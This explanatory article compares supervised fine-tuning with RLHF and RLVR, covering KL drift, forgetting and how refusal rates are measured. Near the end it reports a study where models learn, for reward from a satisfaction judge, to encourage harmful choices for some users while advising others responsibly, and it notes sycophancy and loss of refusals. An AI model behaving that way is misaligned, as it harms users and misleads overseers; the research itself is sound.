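# Why supervised fine-tuning can change a language model's behaviour more than RLHF, and how the change is measured

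## What supervised fine-tuning and preference-based training do to a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to further train a language model that has already learned to predict text. In SFT, developers supply an answer to each prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. In RLHF, the model generates its own answers, a second model scores them as a stand-in for human judges, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use both to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that SFT moves a model further from where it started than reinforcement learning does, and that it erases more of the model's earlier abilities, sometimes including its refusals. The two methods differ in several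 ways at once, so judging that claim requires some notation.

### A model as a distribution over answers

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer y to the prompt x, written π(y | x). The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and form a distribution. A model's behaviour is a property of this distribution. For example, when asked how to build a bomb, a model that refuses to explain puts nearly all of its probability on refusals. Training adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers from which the model computes π. The same weights serve every prompt, so training on maths problems can change the answers to questions about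 bombs.

SFT works from a dataset of prompts with supplied answers, and it minimises the average of

SFT loss = −log π(supplied answer | x)

An answer with probability 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and only an answer with probability 1 has a loss of zero. Since the probabilities add up to 1, raising the probability of the supplied answer takes probability away from other answers, some of which may be just as good. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists among the method's limitations that it treats one reference answer as the only correct one when several would be valid. The loss also has no term that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, so only the size and number of the training steps limit how far it moves.

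The supplied answers used to come mostly from people, but now they often come from other models. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open training recipe from Amazon whose SFT stage uses 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the same two models wrote the roughly 2.3 million reasoning traces used to train the "Think" version of the open model Olmo 3. SFT therefore often trains a model to reproduce text that it would have been unlikely to write itself.

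### KL divergence

To state how far training has moved a model, researchers need a measure of the difference between two distributions. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P || Q) = sum over all answers y of P(y) × log[P(y) / Q(y)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a starting model (the model just before the training in question) gives two possible answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the tuned model gives them 0.5 and 0.5. Then

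KL(start || tuned) = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats

KL(tuned || start) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 nats

The order can matter much more than this. If tuning had nearly eliminated the second answer, leaving probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, KL(start || tuned) would be 0.43 and KL(tuned || start) only 0.18. KL(start || tuned) is more sensitive when an old answer disappears because it averages over the starting model's answers.

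A tuned model's drift is its KL divergence from the starting model on a stated set of prompts. A drift figure means little unless it comes with the prompts and the order in which the divergence takes the two models.

### Reward in place of a supplied answer

RLHF needs a reward before it can train the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Developers sample pairs of answers from a model that has already had SFT and ask people which answer in each pair is better. They then fit a reward model, a network that gives a prompt and an answer a single score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people choose. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer an answer that scores one point higher 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher 88% of the time.

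Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

RLHF objective = expected reward − β × KL(tuned || start)

The expectation is over answers that the model generates during training. β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model, here the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

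The exact best solution to this objective multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they total 1. In the example above, if the second answer has a reward of 1 and the first has a reward of 0, a β of 0.72 changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each. A β of 0.1 would give the second answer a probability above 99.9%. An answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward.

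Both methods can therefore be seen as pulling the model towards a target distribution. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) show in *Retaining by Doing* that minimising the SFT loss minimises the forward KL, KL(target || model), where the target is the distribution the supplied answers come from. Maximising the penalised reward minimises the reverse KL, KL(model || target), where the target is the reweighted starting model just described. Of the two targets, only the RLHF one is built from the starting model.

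**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around: if the best model is the starting model reweighted by reward, then the ratio between a model's probabilities and the starting model's implies a reward. Putting that implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss on pairs of answers,

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of the better answer − log-ratio of the worse answer])

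where each log-ratio is log[π(y | x) / start(y | x)] and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Each update raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Training needs no fresh answers, only a fixed file of pairs, which makes it cheap. When Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, compared it with RLHF by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, for a slightly better average score. DPO sits awkwardly in any contrast between SFT and RLHF. Its objective is that of RLHF, but like SFT it learns from a dataset collected beforehand.

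**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Lambert and colleagues, who introduced the name, kept the RLHF objective but gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained on roughly 30,000 prompts, which were either maths problems with known solutions or instructions that a program can check, such as writing a required number of paragraphs. The method doesn't need anyone to judge quality, but it does need a checker, so it suits maths and code and is of little use where no checker exists.

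Recent RLVR experiments mostly use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same prompt many times (64 in that work), and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, it scores +1.73 and the three wrong ones score −0.58 each. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. PPO instead compares the reward with an expected reward estimated by a second network, and GRPO avoids the computation that network requires. GRPO is distinct from RLVR, though people often use the names interchangeably. *DeepSeekMath* itself applied GRPO to the scores of a learned reward model.

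RLVR often omits the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models dropped it, and cites the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as recent cases. With β at zero, RLVR has no more explicit constraint keeping it near the starting model than SFT does. The two objectives still differ in how narrowly they specify the resulting distribution. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) models an SFT run as a series of checkpoints whose fit to a target distribution never gets worse, and an RLVR run as a series whose expected reward never falls. Many distributions earn the same reward, some close to the starting model and some far from it, and without the penalty RLVR's objective scores them equally.

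### Whose answers the model learns from

On-policy data are answers sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as people, another model, or an older version of the same model. PPO and GRPO are at least approximately on-policy, because they sample new answers as the model changes. Ordinary SFT is off-policy. DPO is usually off-policy too, even when the starting model generated the answer pairs, because the pairs stay fixed while the model changes during training.

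Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compare the two losses in *RL's Razor*. SFT averages −log π(y | x) over answers from an outside source. Reinforcement learning averages −A × log π(y | x) over the model's own answers, where A is the normalised reward, positive for good answers and negative for bad ones. The methods therefore differ in the source of the answers and the use of negative examples, but neither difference is necessary. A developer can sample answers from the current model, discard the wrong ones and apply the SFT loss to the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues note that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a weight of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. "SFT against RL" therefore covers several choices, and an experiment that varies them all together cannot show which one caused the result.

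### The order of training

Training normally starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text, then moves to SFT and then to preference-based or reward-based stages. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, is the historical template for this sequence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was made. OpenAI applied SFT to GPT-3 using about 13,000 prompts with human-written demonstrations, fitted a reward model to human rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then ran PPO on another 31,000 prompts with a KL penalty for diverging from the SFT model. The PPO stage lowered scores on some public benchmarks.

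Later recipes keep SFT near the start but vary the order of the other stages. Tülu 3 uses SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5, another open model, puts reinforcement learning before DPO. Rufus-Air has eight stages, starting with SFT and ending with RLHF. One experimental line of OLMo 3, however, skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

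If the SFT stage changes a model more than the RLHF stage does, that is weak evidence about SFT as a method, because the stages also differ in starting point, purpose and size. SFT usually comes first, so it starts from the least-trained model. Chang and colleagues expect their SFT stage to establish the answer format and a broad range of abilities, which the later stages refine. A stage with that purpose would probably change the model a lot under any loss function. The SFT stage also tends to use more data. Tülu 3 used about 939,000 prompts for SFT, some thirty times as many as for RLVR.

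Tülu 3 shows that how far a model drifts during training depends on its starting point as well as on the training method. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on grade-school maths problems from two checkpoints of the same lineage, one taken after SFT and the other after SFT and DPO. Both runs reached the same level of reward, but at the same β the run from the SFT checkpoint ended with a larger KL divergence from its starting checkpoint, presumably because that checkpoint was worse at the task and needed to improve more.

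A fair test applies both methods to the same starting model and the same task. Shenfeld and colleagues did this in their language experiments with a small Qwen 2.5 model, and Chen and colleagues did it with Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. All of these were "instruct" models, which their developers had already trained to be assistants. The controlled evidence is therefore most directly relevant to further training, such as when a company adapts a finished open model to its own task, and less so to the SFT stage that first turns a model into an assistant.

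### Three versions of the claim

"SFT changes a model more" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

- **More drift.** After SFT, the model's distribution over answers lies further from the starting model, in KL divergence on stated prompts, than after reinforcement learning that reached the same performance on the new task.
- **More forgetting.** After SFT, performance falls further on tasks that were not part of the training. Chen and colleagues measure this as the average drop in accuracy across such tasks.
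- **More loss of safety behaviour.** After SFT, the model answers a larger share of harmful requests harmfully, even when the training data held nothing harmful. Cho and colleagues test this version.

A model can drift a lot by adopting a new layout or tone and still solve every problem it solved before. Its behaviour could also shift slightly on maths prompts but substantially on harmful requests, and measuring drift on the maths prompts alone would miss the larger shift. Forgetting and changes in safety overlap more, because refusal is a behaviour the model learned earlier and can lose. Chen and colleagues therefore include two safety datasets among the tasks they test but don't train on.

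The claim is also usually made about RLHF, but these experiments use other forms of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues use RLVR, and Cho and colleagues evaluate RLVR on mathematics and code. Shenfeld and colleagues use a binary reward for success or failure, with no KL penalty. RLHF differs from all of these because it uses open-ended prompts, a learned reward that a model can exploit and, usually, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty should reduce drift, but the learned reward could increase it, since human judges may favour answers that differ from the starting model's in many respects besides correctness. Cho and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to RLHF. They list it with SFT among the methods that weaken safety behaviour, and argue that a learned reward makes it hard to separate gains in ability from losses in safety.

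## Measuring how far a model's answers have moved

The definition of drift sums over every answer a model could give, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. Researchers therefore estimate drift from a sample of answers, and their choice of method can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. Drift is also only an indirect guide to whether the model has kept its earlier abilities and still refuses harmful requests. To find that out, researchers have to test the model's behaviour, and those tests also have errors.

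### Estimating drift from samples

Estimating KL(start || tuned) takes five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Sample one or more answers to each prompt from the starting model.
3. Compute the log-probability of each answer under both models, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
4. Subtract the tuned model's figure from the starting model's. The result is the log-ratio, log[start(y | x) / tuned(y | x)].
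5. Average the log-ratios over all answers and prompts.

If an answer has a log-probability of −40 under the starting model and −46 under the tuned one, its log-ratio is 6, so the tuned model is about 400 times less likely to write it. Individual log-ratios can be negative, but their average approaches the true divergence as the sample grows.

The estimate can approach the true drift slowly as samples are added. In the earlier example, the probabilities of the model's two answers went from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, a drift of 0.193 nats. The log-ratio is 0.47 for the first answer and −0.92 for the second, so an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.055, more than a quarter of the drift. Rare answers are a bigger problem. If tuning has almost eliminated an answer that the starting model gave once in 500 times, a sample of 100 will probably miss the change entirely.

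*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes a way to reduce this noise. At each position in a sampled answer, both models produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary, not only for the token sampled. The program can therefore compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position and add up the results along the answer. The expected value is the same as before, but the variance is lower. If the two answers in the example were single tokens, this method would give 0.193 with no sampling error. The method was not yet widely used in RLHF when the paper appeared.

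### Direction, prompts and length

To estimate KL(tuned || start), researchers sample from the tuned model in step 2 and reverse the subtraction. The RLHF penalty uses this direction, and reinforcement learning already generates the samples. KL(start || tuned) is more convenient for comparing methods because one set of answers from the starting model works for every tuned model. With KL(tuned || start), each tuned model writes its own answers, and a model that has learned to write long ones accumulates more divergence simply because there are more tokens to add up. Averaging over the answers in an SFT dataset estimates neither direction, because neither model wrote them.

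The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Researchers usually measure drift on prompts from the new task, because they already have them. Training acts most directly on these prompts, so the drift measured on them may be much larger or smaller than the drift on anything else a user might ask.

Some researchers report the divergence for the whole answer, and others divide it by the number of tokens. The same change can therefore be reported as 10 nats for a 500-token answer or as 0.02 nats per token.

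The drift figures from Chen and colleagues show how misleading a comparison across papers could be. They estimated KL(start || tuned) from 100 evaluation examples for each of 18 combinations of model, task and method, and the results range from 0.4 to 1,254.7. They don't specify the unit, though values in the hundreds make sense only as totals. Much of the range comes from the task. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the small Llama model drifted by 70.6 after RLVR with GRPO. That is more than either model drifted after SFT on instruction following or general knowledge, where the highest figure was 61.1. SFT on Countdown produced drifts of roughly 800 to 1,250. A reader who found the 70.6 in one paper and the 61.1 in another would conclude that reinforcement learning moves models further, although SFT caused more drift on every task.

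### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

Researchers care about drift largely because *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) argues that drift on the new task predicts forgetting on old tasks, whichever training method caused the drift. If so, a developer could monitor forgetting without any data from the old tasks, which nobody could list in full for a general-purpose model.

Testing this takes many training runs, so they did most of the work with a small image classifier. They trained a three-layer network on two tasks: recognising items of clothing and labelling handwritten digits by parity. In the parity task, any even digit counts as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different distributions over labels are equally accurate. They then trained the network further on parity alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Some runs used reinforcement learning with a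 reward for correct parity, and others used SFT on arbitrary correct labels, such as "0" for every even digit. Each method contributed about 500 data points.

For each candidate measure of change, a quadratic curve was fitted to forgetting as a function of that measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
| --- | --- |
| KL(start ‖ tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
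| KL(tuned ‖ start) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Measures of the model's outputs mostly did better than measures of its internals. Runs with two different arbitrary labelings also fell on the same curve, which is good evidence that drift captures something the choice of labels does not. The evidence for preferring one direction of KL over the other is weak, because their R² values differed by only 0.03 in one toy task. The 500 points include intermediate checkpoints from the same runs, so they are not 500 independent measurements.

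The R² was 0.71 in the language-model experiments, which compared SFT with GRPO on tasks where a program could check success. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit than the classifier's to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors around the curve average zero. Noise is a plausible cause, since the classifier has only ten possible outputs and its KL can be computed without sampling. But the errors around any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, so this average doesn't show whether the cause is noise or a missing variable.

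Chen and colleagues found a looser relationship between drift and forgetting. They compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT, one using answers from a larger model and one using correct answers sampled beforehand from the starting model. Across their 18 combinations, the Pearson correlation was 0.52, or a linear R² of 0.27. The rank correlation was similar, at 0.54, so the very large Countdown figures don't explain the looser relationship.

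In all six pairings of model and task, GRPO had both the least drift and the least forgetting. Between the two kinds of SFT, drift predicted forgetting poorly. In four of the six pairings, the model that had drifted less forgot more. Drift also predicted poorly across models. The small Qwen model trained on its own earlier answers to general-knowledge questions drifted by only 3.0 but lost 14 percentage points on other tasks, while the Llama model that drifted by 70.6 under GRPO lost nothing.

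Two other experiments had similar results. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards the ones that score well. Under evolution strategies, drift rose through training as accuracy on an old task fell. Under GRPO, drift and accuracy were not associated, but this run had a KL penalty, which may have kept drift within a harmless range. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) covers training on new documents without reinforcement learning. Per-token KL correlated moderately with forgetting on one dataset and often negatively on another, although there were only six data points for each model and dataset.

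Drift therefore seems useful for separating SFT from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but much less useful for ranking runs within either group. A strong correlation across pooled runs can arise from the gap between the groups alone, so it is risky to use drift as a proxy for forgetting, as *GFT* (2026) does with average KL on the training data. *GFT* also reports accuracy on tasks outside the training set, which is better evidence of forgetting.

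Another approach measures the model's distance from the supplied answers rather than from the starting model. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, call this distance policy-label divergence and approximate it by the SFT loss on held-out examples. They argue that forgetting begins when this loss starts to rise. In their example, a small Qwen model trained on maths by SFT, held-out loss reached its lowest recorded value at step 1,000 and then rose. Accuracy on a science benchmark had already fallen from 66.9% to 52.3% by then, and it fell to 45.2% by step 5,000, so about two-thirds of the forgetting happened before the loss started to rise.

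### What a small drift guarantees

Whatever its value as a predictor, drift does put a strict limit on how much behaviour can change. Suppose s(y) is any score between 0 and 1 for an answer y, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. On a given prompt, training changes the expected score by

sum over all answers y of [start(y) − tuned(y)] × s(y)

This sum is largest when s is 1 for every answer that became less likely and 0 for every answer that became more likely. It then equals the total probability that training took away from some answers and gave to others, which is the total variation distance. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Averaging over prompts preserves the inequality, so

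change in average score ≤ √(drift / 2)

Total variation is the same in both directions, so the bound holds with either KL(start || tuned) or KL(tuned || start). In the two-answer example, if the first answer scores 1 and the second scores 0, the average score falls by 0.30. The drift of 0.193 gives a bound of 0.31.

A drift of 0.02 nats allows a refusal rate to change by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 points, so a drift of tens of nats places no limit on the change in behaviour. The drift in the formula must be the total for whole answers. A drift of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens, which is too large for the formula to give a useful bound. If the figures from Chen and colleagues are totals, even the smallest, 0.4 nats, would allow a change of 45 points.

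Khan and colleagues give a bound twice as large, √(2 × drift), because their proof allows the score to change by up to twice the total variation. A score between 0 and 1 can change by at most the total variation itself.

The bound holds only on the prompts where drift is measured, which limits what the theorem in *TMS* can explain. The theorem covers drift on the evaluation prompts, but the paper's plot of forgetting rising with drift uses drift on the new task, and no inequality relates the two.

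Averaging can hide a large change even within a single set of prompts. Suppose 1% of the prompts are harmful requests, drift on those is 2 nats, and drift on the rest is zero. The average is only 0.02 nats, but a drift of 2 nats is enough for the refusal rate on the harmful requests to fall from 99% to about 13%.

### Counting lost abilities

Researchers usually measure forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on tasks the model wasn't trained on, using test scores rather than probabilities. After training a model to follow instructions, Chen and colleagues tested it on five such tasks. If the model lost 20 points on one safety test and none on the other four tasks, the average drop would be 4 points.

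Gains on other benchmarks can completely hide such a loss in the average. *CFA* (2026) examines 68 reinforcement-learning runs on models that handle images as well as text. In 20 of them, the average score fell by less than 5% or rose, while the score on the worst benchmark fell by more than 20%. One GRPO run improved by 0.4% on average but fell by 40.5% on a benchmark that tests counting. The same happens in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on synthetic news articles lost about 8 points on average over seven benchmarks, but 25 points on maths and 15 on instruction following.

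There are two common fixes. *CFA* reports the average over the k worst benchmarks, from k = 1 up to the whole set, while Khan and colleagues treat every gain as zero. With either method, measurement noise can look like forgetting. If a model has not changed at all but each benchmark has a random error of 2 points, treating gains as zero gives an average loss of 0.8 points, and the worst of ten benchmarks will typically be down by about 3 points. Errors of that size are too small to explain a 40% fall, but they matter when one training method appears to cause a 1-point loss and another a 2-point loss.

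Accuracy on a single benchmark can hide changes, just as an average over several benchmarks can, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. If a model gets 70% of 1,000 questions right before and after training, it may have lost 100 correct answers and gained 100 different ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore compares the results question by question. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and counts the opposite change separately as a gain. Some of the lost answers were lucky guesses, so the method subtracts an estimate of the changes expected by chance. In the paper's example, accuracy on four-option questions drops from 80% to 70%, and the correction reduces the raw forgetting of 10% to about 6%.

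*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) extends the pairing to successive checkpoints. It tracks the probability of a correct answer to each prompt and totals the rises and falls separately. A prompt that goes from 0.6 to 0.2 and back to 0.6 shows no overall change but adds 0.4 to each total. The totals reveal abilities that a model loses and recovers during reinforcement learning, which a before-and-after comparison would count as unchanged. Noise at each checkpoint also adds to the totals, so they grow with the number of checkpoints even if the model doesn't change.

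Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. On a safety test of 440 prompts, where a model answers about 30% harmfully, the difference between two separately measured rates has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If only a tenth of the prompts changed outcome between the two models, using the paired differences halves that margin to about 3 points.

Shenfeld and colleagues caution that a drop in accuracy may be partly due to a format mismatch rather than lost ability. For example, a model may still give the correct answer, but no longer in the format the scoring program accepts.

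### Measuring safety behaviour

The standard safety measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of a model's answers to harmful requests that a classifier or another language model judges harmful. This rate varies more than a single percentage can show. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues applied SFT to a small Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using two sets of harmless instructions. They repeated every run with five random seeds, keeping the data and settings the same. They tested a total of 150 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories.

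In the most extreme case, the same recipe gave a harmful-response rate of 73% or 82% depending on the seed. When answers were sampled at random, results also varied between repeated tests of the same model, generally more for tuned models than for the originals. A higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, raised the average rate for the Llama models and had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. In every comparison, though, training on the harmless datasets raised the rate substantially above the starting model's. The finding that SFT can weaken refusals therefore holds despite this noise, but the noise could account for an 8-point difference between one SFT run and one reinforcement-learning run.

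The judge adds errors too. The SORRY-Bench judge is a language model trained on 2,640 hand-labelled examples, and it agreed with human labels at 81% by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Errors that affect all models equally mostly shrink the differences between them. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. If two models give harmful answers 5% and 25% of the time, their measured rates will be 14% and 30%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

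A judge's errors are more damaging when training itself makes the judge less reliable. For example, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) applied SFT to four Llama and Qwen models, in some runs on multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Some of the models then also answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, marked many of these letters as unsafe. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the measured harmful-response rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, though much of what the classifier flagged could not have helped anyone do harm.

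This error could bias comparisons between SFT and RLHF. SFT on short fixed answers seems more likely than reinforcement learning to leave a model replying in a strange format, so a judge that makes this error would tend to exaggerate how much SFT reduces safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, alongside the safety score. Reading a sample of the answers would also catch the problem.

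Even on coherent answers, judges can give different results because they measure different things. The SORRY-Bench judge scores whether the model complied, and Llama Guard scores whether the answer is harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions, the harmfulness rate fell between the first and fifth pass through the data while compliance rose overall. A model can comply without doing harm, as in Fraser and colleagues' example of a request for political insults to use at a family dinner. One tuned model replied with a harmless remark about the economy and the other with a list of abuse. The judge counted both as compliance, but a toxicity classifier scored the first 0.04 and the second 0.90.

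The choice of test requests can determine whether a model seems safer or less safe after fine-tuning. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, SFT on grade-school maths made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model safer than the starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on requests from another benchmark, BeaverTails.

Researchers who measure a model's harmful-response rate should also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. As Fraser and colleagues note, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Researchers need both rates to distinguish two kinds of change, which probably call for different remedies. If refusals of harmful requests fall from 95% to 80% and refusals of harmless ones from 20% to 5%,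 the model has become more permissive with both kinds of request. If only refusals of harmful requests fall, the model has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

All of these tests use openly harmful requests, so they may miss changes caused by RLHF. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with GRPO on rewards from a language model that simulated user satisfaction. This is closer to RLHF than RLVR is, though no human supplied the feedback. Some simulated users wanted approval for harmful choices, such as taking up smoking to stay thin, and models could earn reward by encouraging them while advising other users responsibly. The researchers scored the harm with a separate judge, so that a model could not do well just by learning what the training judge rewarded, and checked the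 scores against three human annotators. A model's earlier score on jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around refusals, barely correlated with how much of this selective harm it learned. Scores for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, strongly predicted it in one of the three environments.

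## Comparisons at equal performance on the new task

A fair comparison measures how much each method has forgotten by the time it reaches the same score on the new task. A model trained with a learning rate (the number that scales every update to the weights) of zero keeps all its old abilities, but only because it learns nothing. Now suppose SFT gains 20 points on a new task and loses 10 elsewhere, while reinforcement learning gains 5 and loses 1. SFT may have forgotten more only because it learned more, so these figures don't show which method forgets less.

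### Tracing the trade-off

Two training runs rarely end at the same score, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models under different settings and plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its accuracy on old tasks. A model lies on its method's Pareto frontier if no other model trained by that method scores higher on one measure without scoring lower on the other. For example, if three SFT runs score 60, 66 and 68 on the new task and 64, 58 and 63 on the old ones, the first and third are on the frontier, but the second isn't, because the third scores higher on both. Shenfeld and colleagues kept the models within 2 accuracy points of each frontier and fitted a curve through them. At any given new-task accuracy, the gap between the SFT and reinforcement-learning curves is the difference in forgetting.

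The quality of a frontier depends on how thoroughly the training settings were searched. The SFT grid had 80 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size (the number of examples averaged in each update) and number of epochs (passes through the data). The reinforcement-learning grid had ten. The larger grid favours SFT, since a frontier keeps only the best runs. However, the lowest learning rate in the SFT grid was 10⁻⁵, and later work suggests that lower rates can matter a great deal.

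### Forgetting after SFT and after reinforcement learning

The language experiments started from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct and covered maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. GRPO and SFT used the same prompts. GRPO sampled 64 answers per prompt and rewarded only success, with no KL penalty. SFT needed worked solutions, which the maths dataset lacked, so Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 answers per problem from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one that reached the right result, which gave them solutions for 96% of the problems. They obtained the chemistry answers in the same way from GPT-4o. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande for commonsense, TruthfulQA for factual accuracy, MMLU for general knowledge, IFEval for instruction following and HumanEval for programming. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

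As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on the old benchmarks stayed nearly flat under GRPO but fell under SFT. The fall was sharpest in maths, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the old performance at moderate new-task accuracy but lost it quickly near the highest accuracies.

A robot experiment had the same outcome. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm, learned to pick up a can, and the researchers checked whether it could still open and close drawers. The SFT demonstrations came from another robot model, and the reinforcement learning used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO.

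Chen and colleagues covered more models, but their main comparison used one setting per method and did not trace a frontier. They trained Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion on one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic (Countdown). For reinforcement learning, they used RLVR with GRPO and a KL penalty. For SFT, they generated answers with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and used a program to discard the wrong ones. They measured forgetting as the average drop over five untrained tasks: the other two target tasks, a set of competition maths problems, and two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The table gives the results for the larger models in percentage points, where a negative loss is a slight improvement.

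| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

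In three of the six rows, GRPO gained more on the new task and lost less on the old ones, so those comparisons don't need matched scores. SFT gained more in the other three. For Qwen on MMLU, it gained one point more than GRPO but lost 14 points more, which the extra learning can hardly explain. The trade-off was much closer for Qwen on instruction following, where SFT gained 7.2 points more and lost 5.4 more. A developer who valued old and new tasks equally would have preferred SFT there. With one run per method, we can't tell how much SFT would have lost if it had stopped at GRPO's gain of 17.0 points. The averages also combine safety with everything else, so the 38.5-point loss doesn't measure lost refusals.

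The largest difference is on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests that measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with a win rate of 41.6%. This fell to 23.5% after SFT on instruction following, 11.6% after SFT on MMLU and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. After reinforcement learning on the same tasks, it was 43.1%, 41.2% and 42.0% respectively. Qwen's win rate started at 36.5% and was 0.4% after SFT on Countdown, compared with 34.6% after reinforcement learning on the same task.

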